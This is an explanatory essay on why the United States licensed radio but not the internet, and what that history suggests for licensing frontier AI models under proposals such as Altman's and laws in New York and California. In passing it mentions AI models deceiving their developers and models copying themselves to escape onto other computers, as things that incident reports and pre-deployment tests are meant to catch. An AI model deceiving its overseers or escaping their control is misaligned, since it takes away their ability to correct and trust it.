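# Radio and internet regulation as precedents for licensing frontier AI

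## Basic terms of licensing, radio and frontier AI

Congress has required radio stations in the United States to have a license since 1912. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, including those for broadcasting, mobile networks, satellites and amateur operators. That count comes from *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) by Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017. By contrast, federal law has never required a license to start an internet service or put up a website.

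Since 2023, people including some AI company executives have proposed licenses for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. These proposals raise the question of why radio came to be licensed and the internet did not, and which of those conditions hold for AI. Most readers will know at most half of the terms involved, so they are defined first.

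### Licenses and their alternatives

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The authority can attach conditions to the license and can revoke it. Governments have long used licenses. Wheeler gives the example of an English act of 1552 that required alehouse keepers to get one, because Parliament wanted to curb "abuses and disorders" on their premises. The act restricted who could keep an alehouse and made keepers answerable for what happened inside.

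Radio licenses work in much the same way. According to the American Historical Association's pamphlet *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), the FCC wanted applicants for a broadcasting station to show sound finances and technical skill (their own or an employee's) and to describe their planned programs. A license then lasted three years; the term is now eight. The FCC could refuse to renew a license and give the frequency to someone else, but it renewed nearly all of them.

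The Radio Act of 1912 made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce, but in 1923 a federal appeals court held that the secretary had to license every applicant who met the statute's requirements, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. A license that the authority can't refuse is hard to tell apart from registration, in which a firm submits its details and the authority puts it on a list.

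New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, resembles a licensing law but for now only requires registration. Its registration section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and the section gives the state no ground for turning a developer away because its model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to file. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state can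 demand further information and write rules, so developers may have to disclose more. The legislature would presumably have to pass another act to give the state a power to refuse.

Reporting is a duty to tell the authority about particular facts or events. California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's will give them 72 hours. Such an incident might be a model theft that leads to someone's death, or a model deceiving its developer, outside testing, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training compute (explained below), and they can continue without waiting for the Commission's consent. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, which takes effect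 in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The safety frameworks required in California and New York come closest to a license condition. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and then comply with it. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones. But developers write the frameworks themselves, and no official approves them beforehand. A breach leads only to a financial penalty, whereas a licensing agency could stop the activity.

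Product certification applies to a product and doesn't require its users to hold a license. Wheeler's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when a child touched it. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC standards, but the child needed no license to play with it. A legally required certificate is itself a sort of permission, so the line between certification and licensing is blurry. The practical difference is who has to ask for permission. With certification, the maker certifies a design once, and then anyone may use the product.

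The remaining approach is liability after harm. Senator Lindsey Graham said at a 2023 hearing on AI that if a ladder doesn't work, you can sue the people who made it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Nobody needs the government's permission to make ladders. Liability puts little burden on careful makers in advance, but it depends on a victim who can still sue and can find a defendant with the money to pay. New York's frontier law creates no new right for injured people to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged. Licensing doesn't rule out liability. In 1934 a federal judge let a defamation suit go ahead against a Kansas City radio station over remarks in a network program from New York, even though the station had no warning of the remarks and no time to cut them off.

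### Frequencies, interference and common carriers

A radio transmitter drives an electric current back and forth in an antenna, and the current sends out a wave. The wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats each second, measured in hertz. An AM station at 1000 on the dial transmits at 1,000 kilohertz, or a million cycles a second. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that people use for signals.

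A receiver's antenna picks up every radio wave that reaches it, and tuning the set filters out everything except a narrow band around one frequency. If two transmitters are using that band, the filter passes both, and turning the dial can't separate them. When one signal spoils another in this way, it is called interference. For example, if two AM stations both broadcast at 1,000 kilohertz, the listener hears both programs at once. If one station drifts to 1,001 kilohertz, the listener also hears a steady whistle at 1,000 hertz, the difference between the two frequencies.

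Radio waves pass through each other unchanged. Interference arises at the receiver, so it depends on the listener's location, each station's power and the time of day (AM signals travel much farther after dark). Two stations can share a frequency if they are far enough apart or broadcast at different times. This is why radio regulators have been concerned with power and hours of operation as well as frequencies.

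Interference is a physical effect, while scarcity depends on how many people want to transmit. In 1946, according to the American Historical Association's pamphlet, the FCC was receiving many more applications for standard broadcasting than it could grant. The scarcity rationale is the argument that government must therefore choose who may transmit. Interference alone does not establish this, because someone could assign frequencies without judging whose programs deserve them.

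The FCC also regulates common carriers, which are networks, such as the telephone system, that must serve all customers on nondiscriminatory terms. For much of the twentieth century, regulators supervised telephone companies' rates and service. Unlike a broadcaster, which chooses its programs and is responsible for them, a telephone company doesn't choose its callers or vet their conversations. This distinction matters for the internet because most early users reached it over telephone lines, so regulators first encountered it through questions about common carriers.

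### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

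Training means running data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly, over and over. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for language models allows six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

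By this rule, training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to complete 10²⁶ operations.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. California and New York both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. The imaginary model falls just below that, and training it on another two trillion tokens would put it over. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the burden falls on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European notification duty starts lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

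A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is the actual concern. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they *could* have, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has those capabilities. They suggest initially identifying such models by a very large amount of compute. They also warn that good data and new algorithms can produce leading performance, and concede that their definition isn't precise enough for regulation.

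Developing a model means training it. Deploying it, under New York's definition, means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Months can pass between the two. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after it had finished training. A company can also use a model heavily without deploying it, and New York requires large developers to submit, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

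Radio law makes a similar split between a permit to construct a station and a license to operate it. The parallel is not exact, because a station that isn't transmitting causes no interference, but someone can steal a model's weights even if its developer never meant to release it.

### Altman's proposal of 2023

Licensing entered the wider AI debate on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

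Graham liked the idea and compared it to nuclear power, where you can't build a plant without permission. He asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman said it clearly should. Christina Montgomery of IBM was much less enthusiastic. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. When Graham pressed her, she said only that some tools should "potentially" be licensed.

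Senator Mazie Hirono then asked what sort of scheme the witnesses had in mind, and whether it would look like the Federal Trade Commission or the FCC. None of them responded by comparing AI with radio. Altman replied that he was thinking of artificial general intelligence and the power it would have, not the models that existed then. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred an approach like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a company would have to make a safety case and outside scientists would review it before the company got its license.

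Altman wanted a model's capabilities to determine whether it needed a license, and he wanted the requirement to cover development as well as release. But an agency can't measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. It would have to forecast them or use a proxy, as later state laws did with compute.

Later in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea further. They distinguished registration and reporting, which give a regulator information, from licensing, which they treated as one possible way to enforce safety standards on deployment and perhaps on development. Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted the agency and the standards, but his years at the FCC had turned him against the license. Altman's own enthusiasm had faded by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Lima-Strong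 (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture", and a press account in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* says he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### Timeline

- 1912: Congress makes it a crime to operate a radio transmitter without a license.
- 1927: The Radio Act creates the Federal Radio Commission, with power to refuse a license on public-interest grounds.
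- 1934: The Communications Act replaces that body with the FCC, which takes on telephones and telegraphs as well.
- 1996: In the Telecommunications Act, Congress adopts a policy of leaving the internet largely unregulated.
- 2023: Altman proposes a licensing agency for AI.
- 2026: California's frontier law takes effect in January, a federal executive order in June sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, and New York opens its register in November.

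## The legislative record on why Congress licensed radio

The licensing system that Congress created in 1912 was closer to registration than to the licensing the FCC does now. Congress did not give an agency the power to refuse broadcasters a license until 1927, after two courts had ruled against the Commerce Department and stations had spent months changing frequencies at will. Historians and economists mostly agree on what happened in those fifteen years but disagree about what lawmakers wanted, which affects how far radio can serve as a precedent. If Congress acted only because signals interfere, radio has little bearing on technologies whose users don't interfere with one another, but the precedent could apply more widely if Congress feared that a few companies would control what the public heard.

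### A law written for ships

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, and much of it concerns the sea. Every station had to give absolute priority to messages about ships in distress, and to stop sending when it heard a distress signal. At important seaports, private stations that interfered with the navy had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The act also reserved wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters for the government. (A wavelength is the distance from one crest of a wave to the next, so a longer wavelength means a lower frequency.)

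Congress did not intend the secretary of commerce, who issued the licenses, to choose among applicants. The House committee's report stated that the bill gave the secretary no such discretion and provided for "an enumeration of the wireless stations of the United States", much like the papers the government already issued to some 25,000 merchant ships. The chairman of the Senate commerce committee told colleagues that the secretary would have to license anyone who applied. The D.C. Circuit later quoted both statements against the government in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923).

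Regular broadcasting to the public began only in November 1920. Herbert Hoover, who became secretary of commerce the next year, had no other law to apply, so his department stretched the 1912 Act to cover it. In September 1921 the department created a class of license for broadcasters and put them all on a single wavelength, 360 meters (about 833 kilohertz). By the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. Hazlett (1990) points out in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that the department itself caused much of the early interference, because it had told more than 500 stations to share one frequency and they didn't always keep to their hours. Hoover began to refuse licenses.

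### Two defeats in court

Intercity, a telegraph company rather than a broadcaster, had been sending messages between New York and other cities since 1920. When its license ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to issue another, saying that no wavelength was left on which it wouldn't interfere with someone. The appeals court ruled in February 1923 that Hoover had to issue the license and that his only discretion was to pick the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

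Hoover used that discretion fully. In 1923 the department opened about 70 channels and gave the clearer ones to larger broadcasters such as AT&T and RCA. It answered new applications slowly, and eventually Hoover agreed to the industry's request to stop granting them. The department also enforced its frequency assignments. *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90* (Hazlett, 2017) recounts that it closed the station of the Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson for drifting off its frequency, and that McPherson telegraphed Hoover to call off "your minions of Satan". The station later returned to its assigned frequency.

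A newcomer could still get on the air by buying a station, because the department normally let the license pass to the buyer. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that every channel was taken. That September RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, about $200,000 for the equipment and the rest for the frequency.

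By then the legal basis for this regulation had collapsed. Zenith, a radio manufacturer near Chicago, had a license to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station didn't want the time. It broadcast at other hours and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the company. He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations into the act itself and withheld any power to add to them. He could find no rule from Congress telling the secretary how to divide the hours between Zenith and General Electric.

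Hoover asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and in July 1926 the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with Wilkerson. Stations still needed a license, but Hoover could not refuse them one, and once licensed they could choose their own frequency, power and hours. According to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes, this had led by December to about 75 new stations, and a similar number of existing ones had switched wavelengths. Lawyers at the time called it "the breakdown of the law".

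### Oak Leaves and the joint resolution

In September 1926 Oak Leaves, a Chicago-area station, was one of those that moved, taking a frequency close to that of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station. WGN had used 302.8 meters (990 kilohertz) since the previous December and had more than half a million listeners, according to Moultry, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. The *Tribune* sued in an Illinois state court. Oak Leaves replied that a gap of 40 kilohertz was enough and blamed any remaining noise on listeners' poor receivers.

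The judge, Francis Wilson, had no radio statute to rely on, so he reasoned by analogy. A business that has made its name known to the public can stop a rival from trading on it, and people who draw water from a river can acquire rights in it. WGN had likewise spent money and taught its listeners where to find it, and Wilson held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". In November 1926 he kept in force, until a final hearing, an order requiring Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilohertz from WGN's frequency.

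This was one trial judge's ruling on a temporary order, and no other court had to follow it. But it showed how interference might end without a licensing authority. The first station on a frequency could sue anyone who came too close, and would never have to persuade an official that its programs deserved the space. Other stations quickly filed similar suits.

On 8 December 1926, a joint resolution of Congress became law. Its text survives in the U.S. Code's *Title 47.-Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. It limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and barred any new license or renewal unless the applicant signed a waiver of "any right or of any claim to any right", against the United States, to a wavelength based on earlier use.

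Hazlett concludes from the timing that Oak Leaves prompted Congress to act. Twight (1998), in *What Congressmen Knew and When They Knew It*, argued that this gets the chronology of Congress's decisions wrong, and Hazlett (1998) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*. The hearings support Twight on the narrow question of whether Oak Leaves gave Congress the idea. Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska proposed a bill against private claims to the airwaves in January 1926, ten months before the ruling. Howell said its purpose was to bring any such claims to the surface "now, and not 25 years from now". Oak Leaves may well have made the matter more urgent, but senators were hostile to private ownership of frequencies before any court had recognized it.

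### The Radio Act of 1927

President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It allowed private parties the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods under federal licenses. It also kept the waiver from the joint resolution. A new Federal Radio Commission could assign each station its frequency, power, hours and location, and was to grant a license if doing so would serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". This test was very loose, but it gave officials a standard to guide their choice, which Wilkerson had looked for in the 1912 Act.

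The commission had five members, each from a different region of the country. No more than three could belong to one party, and none could have a financial stake in radio. The House bill, by Wallace White of Maine, would have left licensing with the secretary of commerce, while the Senate bill, by Clarence Dill of Washington, would have given it to a commission. As a compromise, the final act had the commission handle licenses for a year and then pass most of its powers to the secretary, keeping appeals and revocations for itself. Congress kept postponing the handover and in December 1929 dropped the deadline.

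### Explanations from Coase, Hazlett, and Moss and Fein

The economist Ronald Coase, writing in 1959, thought radio licensing rested on a mistake. Lawmakers saw that there were too few frequencies to meet demand and concluded that government had to assign them, when it could have defined rights to frequencies and sold them, as happens with land. In his account, Congress meant well but never seriously considered a market. He supported this with statements by officials, the most striking from a 1943 Supreme Court opinion in which the Court defended licensing as a kind of traffic control.

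Hazlett calls this the "error theory" and rejects it. In his account, lawmakers understood property rights in frequencies but turned them down because they stood to gain more from licensing. Established stations would get free frequencies and protection from newcomers, while politicians would gain influence over stations that depended on them for renewal. Hazlett describes the 1927 Act as a deal to share the rent, which is economists' term for the extra profit from holding something scarce.

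Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Coase got the history wrong but think Hazlett is too quick to assume selfishness. They argue that lawmakers feared a few owners would buy up the frequencies and control political speech. This fear depended on both radio's power to sway the public and the limited number of stations. Newspapers could also sway the public, but their number wasn't limited, so Congress saw no need to license them.

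Hazlett's account depends on frequencies being scarce as much as Moss and Fein's does. If anyone could have opened another station nearby, a license would have had little resale value and a monopoly of the airwaves would have been hard to keep.

### What lawmakers heard from 1924 to 1926

The hearings are hard to reconcile with Coase's account. In January and February 1926 Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, explained to senators how the market worked. Two Washington stations shared a wavelength and settled the hours between themselves. When someone sold a station, the department recognized the buyer "as stepping into the shoes of the licensee". Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked whether one company could monopolize Chicago by buying up its stations. Davis answered that nobody had done so, and that a station would be worth little to its owner's heirs or creditors if the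 license couldn't go with it. Couzens didn't object to owners selling their equipment, but he didn't want them to charge for a government privilege.

A 1924 article in the *American Economic Review* had also raised the question of whether wavelengths should go to private owners by "priority of discovery and occupation". Shortly after the act passed, White said that some members had expected the courts to establish such an ownership right if Congress did nothing.

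Part of Coase's claim survives. These exchanges concern ownership by first use and private resale, and they don't show anyone considering a sale by the government, which is what Coase had in mind. Hazlett answers that hundreds of stations were already on the air by 1926, and an auction would have dispossessed them. But the idea of a government sale does seem to have been foreign to the industry for a long time. The president of CBS said in 1958 that he had never considered it, and when Coase presented it to the FCC, the first question was whether this was all a big joke.

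Witnesses at the same hearings repeatedly expressed fear of monopoly. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no "single person or group" should have the right to decide what the American people heard, and asked for temporary permits to keep the airwaves in public hands. A spokesman for independent stations warned that an executive in a quiet office might one day allow only one kind of religion, politics or soap on the air. These stations competed with AT&T and RCA, so they also had a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Hoover's own record was mixed, since his department had given the big companies the clearer channels the year before.

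Representative Luther Johnson of Texas gave the fullest version of the monopoly argument in a 1926 House debate. Johnson said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, someone could still start another, but if it bought most of the powerful radio stations, the public would be "helpless to establish others" unless the government stepped in. Johnson then opposed the House bill because it didn't go far enough against monopoly, which makes it easier to believe the concern was sincere.

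Hazlett's best evidence comes from outside Congress. At Hoover's radio conference in November 1925, before the breakdown, the National Association of Broadcasters proposed a resolution that any law should base licenses on "the needs of the public", with due consideration for existing stations. The conference also voted against extending the broadcast band from 1,500 to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have increased the number of frequencies by about half. So established stations were asking for a public-interest test and opposing more frequencies when interference was not a serious problem. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union recognized this in April 1926, when he wrote that the proposed legislation was framed in terms of the public interest but would operate for private profit.

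The industry didn't get everything it wanted, though. RCA and the broadcasters' association backed White's bill, but the independent commission came from Dill's. After the Oak Leaves decision, many owners hoped for permanent property rights in their channels, and Congress made them sign away any such claim. Hazlett replies that free licenses and protection from newcomers were still very valuable to them. He is probably right, but this suggests that the act was the established stations' second choice.

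### The clauses on monopoly and foreign owners

The 1927 Act prohibited unlawful monopolization of radio communication and barred common ownership of radio and wire systems. Lawmakers had AT&T in mind. A broadcaster found to have violated the antitrust laws could also lose its license. Congress would have had little reason to include these clauses if the Act had been a bargain with the largest companies, so they are evidence for Moss and Fein's view.

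The legislative record doesn't fully explain why Congress kept the frequencies public instead of recognizing private rights and capping how many stations one company might own. Moss and Fein concede that the drafters never fully explained why antitrust law wouldn't be enough. They presume the drafters found the reason too obvious to state: antitrust law protects trade, whereas Congress wanted to protect a diversity of voices and to let the commission act before anyone had broken a law. The FCC did describe its powers in those terms when it wrote rules for the radio networks in 1941, but that was fourteen years later, and the FCC was a different agency from the one Congress had created in 1927.

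The act also denied licenses to foreigners and to any company with a foreign director or officer, or with more than a fifth of its voting stock owned by foreigners. Moss and Fein use this against Hazlett, arguing that a station owner gains nothing from a rule that excludes some possible buyers, and that Congress would have had no reason to care about a buyer's nationality if frequencies had been an ordinary resource.

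The rule was not new in 1927, which weakens the argument. The 1912 Act, as quoted in Wilkerson's opinion, already limited licenses to citizens and to companies incorporated in the United States or Puerto Rico. Radio in 1912 carried telegrams and distress calls, and no station had a mass audience to sway, so the original motive was more likely naval security. In 1927 Congress added a check on directors and shareholders. For that addition, Moss and Fein can cite White, who said in 1924 that radio within the country should be in the hands of "those loyal to this country", though he could have meant either propaganda or military messages.

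One difficulty Moss and Fein list for their own account is that the act licensed every user of radio, including ships and amateurs, who had no influence over elections. If political monopoly had been the only worry, Congress could have left everyone but the broadcasters to the market. A simple explanation is that all of them already had licenses under the 1912 Act, and Congress carried the system over.

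The other difficulty is the width of the broadcast band. More channels would have meant more owners, so anyone afraid of monopoly should have wanted them. In April 1927 the new commission refused to widen the band, saying that this would inconvenience listeners. Hazlett considers this an obvious pretext, because listeners could have kept their old sets and heard the same stations. Established stations preferred the band as it was, but the historian Richard R. John (2025) notes that the makers of radio sets did too, because programs on new wavelengths might make their receivers obsolete. The commission made its decision after the act had passed, so it is only indirect evidence of what Congress intended.

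### Hoover's response to Zenith

Hoover's conduct in 1926 is the most suspicious part of the story. The government didn't appeal *Zenith*, even though it was a lower court's decision and conflicted with the appeals court's statement in *Intercity* that the secretary could choose a station's wavelength. Hoover had earlier said he would welcome a test case. Nearly all the broadcasters urged him to regulate by common consent while Congress deliberated, and the *New York Times* asked for a stopgap arrangement, but he declined. He had held a radio conference every year since 1922, but he held none in 1926. Hazlett infers that Hoover let the confusion grow to force Congress to act. Twight also finds "strategic orchestration" behind the perceived chaos, and traces a key legal opinion, presumably Donovan's, to personal ties between officials.

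The lack of an appeal in Zenith is weaker evidence than the rest. Zenith was a criminal case that ended in a finding for the defendants on agreed facts, and the government generally can't appeal an acquittal, so it may have been unable to appeal. It could have brought a new case in another court and relied on Intercity, but Donovan's opinion made that awkward. The refusal to arrange a voluntary truce is harder to excuse, because Hoover had managed the industry by agreement for years.

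Even if Hoover did let the chaos build, this shows only that he wanted a statute, which he had publicly asked for in January 1923 in Radio Broadcast's *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*. A secretary who feared a radio trust would have had reason to wait for Congress, and so would one who wanted power over stations. Hoover told the 1925 conference that preventing interference was a federal job, but that choosing who could broadcast should not be left entirely to one official and that local communities should have a large voice in it. This suggests he wasn't seeking that power for himself, although White's bill, which he supported, would have given it to the secretary.

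### Speeches as evidence of motive

Speeches are good evidence of what people knew. Davis could not have described the trade in licenses to the Senate without understanding it, and the senators who questioned him clearly understood him. This is why Coase's account has held up worst of the three.

Speeches are much weaker evidence of why people voted as they did. A senator who wanted power over broadcasters would have had good reason to warn of monopoly. Dill wrote in February 1927 that chaos on the air would be "righted as a matter of business" and that the government must always keep "complete and absolute control of the right to use the air". Hazlett quotes this as a politician's claim to power, but Moss and Fein could equally quote it as a warning against private control. They acknowledge that coherent arguments don't prove good motives, but add that if the talk of monopoly was a cover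 for self-interest, lawmakers "put on a phenomenal show". That overstates how much pretence a cover would require. Members of Congress can repeat a popular argument without conspiring, and some may have believed it while others found it useful.

The commission favored large commercial stations after 1927, but this does not by itself show that Congress intended it to. Decker and Moss (2014), in *Capturing History*, trace the practice of inferring intent from results to the economist George Stigler, who held that a policy's real aims should be deduced from its actual effects. They object that a historian who infers motives from a theory can't then use those motives as evidence for the theory.

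Hazlett (2014), in an article on the Communications Act of 1934, makes a better argument of this type. By then Congress had watched the commission at work for seven years, and it re-enacted the 1927 Act in whole. If the results had been an accident, Congress could have corrected them then. This is fair evidence that the Congress of 1934 found the outcome acceptable. It is weaker evidence about what Congress intended in 1927, because the members voting then had no results to look at.

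## The regulatory record on why the internet was not licensed

Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 regulated telephone companies as common carriers. They had to file their prices and terms with the FCC in documents called tariffs, and they generally needed its approval before building new interstate lines. In the 1960s businesses began using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide whether a company that sold computing over those lines was also a carrier and would therefore need its permission to operate.

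### The Computer Inquiries

The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first computers of the ARPANET, the military-funded network that grew into the internet. At the time, an airline or a stockbroker might rent time on a mainframe in another city and lease a telephone line to reach it. The FCC received thousands of pages of comments and hired the Stanford Research Institute to summarize them.

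In its final decision, in 1971, the FCC left data processing unregulated. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), an FCC staff paper, explains that the FCC believed the Act gave it wide power over services offered by wire but did not oblige it to use that power everywhere. The FCC found "no natural or economic barriers to free entry" into data processing, so it expected competition to make regulation unnecessary.

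The FCC was more worried about the telephone companies. A telephone company that sold data processing could give its rivals poor lines, or none. It could also charge the costs of its data business to its telephone customers, who had no other provider, and then undercut its competitors. The 1971 rules, known as Computer I, therefore required a telephone company to sell data processing through a separate affiliate and to treat competitors as well as it treated that affiliate. According to *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”* (Blevins, 2016), the affiliate needed its own equipment, officers and directors, and the rule covered carriers with revenues above $1 million. The rule made no difference to AT&T, by far the largest carrier, because a 1956 antitrust settlement already barred it from any business except communications.

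Under Computer I, the FCC would decide case by case whether a service that mixed computing with communications was mainly one or the other. One such service was message switching, an ancestor of email in which a computer stored a written message and sent it on. Blevins thinks the uncertainty probably held these services back, although the FCC applied the rules in only two cases in six years, both involving established carriers. Companies that openly sold data transmission did need approval. Telenet, a commercial offshoot of the ARPANET, got the FCC's permission to operate as a carrier in 1974, so part of the early data network business was in effect licensed.

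The second inquiry, Computer II, ended in 1980 with a simpler division. A basic service only moved information from one place to another, and an enhanced service did anything more. When someone calls a voicemail system, for example, the call is a basic service and the voicemail is an enhanced one. The FCC kept basic services under Title II and freed all enhanced services from it. Telephone companies that owned lines had to separate the basic part of any enhanced service and sell it to competitors on the same published terms. AT&T also had to put its enhanced services in a separate company.

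In Computer III (1986), the FCC replaced the separate-company requirement with accounting rules and other safeguards. Telephone companies still had to sell basic service to their rivals at tariffed rates. Federal courts struck down much of Computer III, and the dispute over it lasted for years.

An internet service provider (ISP) counted as an enhanced service. To start one, a person needed a computer, some modems and a few business telephone lines, which the telephone company had to supply at a published price. They did not have to apply to the FCC or show that the service was in the public interest. The FCC kept residual authority over enhanced services, so it could have tried to regulate them later.

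### Modems, lines and prices

For most of the 1960s, AT&T's tariff barred customers from attaching any device it hadn't supplied to the public telephone network. The rule covered modems, which turn a computer's data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, had built the Carterfone, which connected a telephone to a two-way radio so that people on ranches and oil fields could take calls. AT&T warned customers not to use it. Carter brought an antitrust suit, the court referred the question to the FCC, and in 1968 the FCC struck the restriction from the tariff.

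AT&T then let customers attach their own equipment only if they also leased a protective device from the company, and several states kept their own restrictions. The FCC issued general rules, called Part 68, in 1975, and a federal appeals court upheld its power to override the states in 1976 and 1977. Part 68 required manufacturers to register their equipment with the FCC before selling it, which was product certification, like the approval of the giggling toy in Wheeler's example. Oxman's claim that manufacturers could then sell equipment without prior permission from the FCC is therefore too generous.

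FCC decisions also changed the lines themselves. In 1963 a small company, MCI, applied to build a microwave link between St. Louis and Chicago for business customers. Microwave links use radio, so MCI needed FCC permits for its stations. AT&T fought the application, and the FCC took until 1969 to approve it. Other companies soon asked to build nearly 2,000 more stations, and in 1971 the FCC adopted general rules letting them into the market. AT&T refused to connect these newcomers to its local networks until the FCC ordered it to.

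AT&T's tariffs had also restricted the sharing and resale of leased lines, so two banks that used the same distant computer might each have to pay for a line that sat idle half the day. The FCC ended those restrictions in 1976. This let a company lease capacity from AT&T, add computing and sell the package, much as ISPs later did.

The price of local calls mattered just as much once ordinary households went online. Long-distance companies had to pay local telephone companies an access charge for each minute of a call, at both ends. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced services from these charges and let them pay the flat monthly rate for an ordinary business line. At one cent a minute, a customer who spent 20 hours a month online would have cost an ISP an extra $12, when a typical subscription in the late 1990s was about $20. Local telephone companies objected, with some justification, that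 ISPs used their networks exactly as long-distance companies did. The exemption was favorable treatment that depended on a system of regulated prices.

By 1999 the United States had more than 6,000 dial-up ISPs, although America Online was by far the largest. Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where customers paid by the minute to dial in, and notes that ISPs earned $15 billion in the United States in 1998 but only $4 billion in all of Europe. The comparison is loose because British customers were paying for ordinary local calls, whereas most Americans already had flat-rate local calls, which the 1983 exemption did not create. The comparison is reasonable evidence that metered calls kept people offline, but it can't show how much of the difference the exemption caused.

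### The backbone and the 1996 Act

AT&T could have ended up running the internet. According to *Radio's Lessons For the Internet*, an article comparing the early years of the two media, AT&T executives lost interest after seeing a demonstration of the ARPANET's technology fail in 1972. The company later turned down an approach about managing the network, and the government kept funding it. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) built a national backbone, a high-capacity network linking smaller ones, and restricted it to research and education.

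That restriction was the closest thing to an entry requirement on the early internet, and the government imposed it as the network's funder. NSF handed the backbone over to private firms in 1995, and no agency took over deciding who could join. Backbone companies such as MCI, Sprint and PSINet exchanged traffic under private contracts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without charge. Telephone carriers, by contrast, had a legal duty to connect with one another.

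In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress wrote the FCC's division between basic and enhanced services into law, renaming them "telecommunications services" and "information services". Congress also declared a policy of preserving a free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". *Digital Tornado* (Werbach 1997), another FCC staff paper, took this as an endorsement of the FCC's existing practice, since the agency had explicitly refused to apply telephone rules to most online services.

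The declaration did not ban licensing. In the same Act, Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, until the Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), and the government still required licenses to export strong encryption software. But the declaration made any plan to license ISPs much harder to defend.

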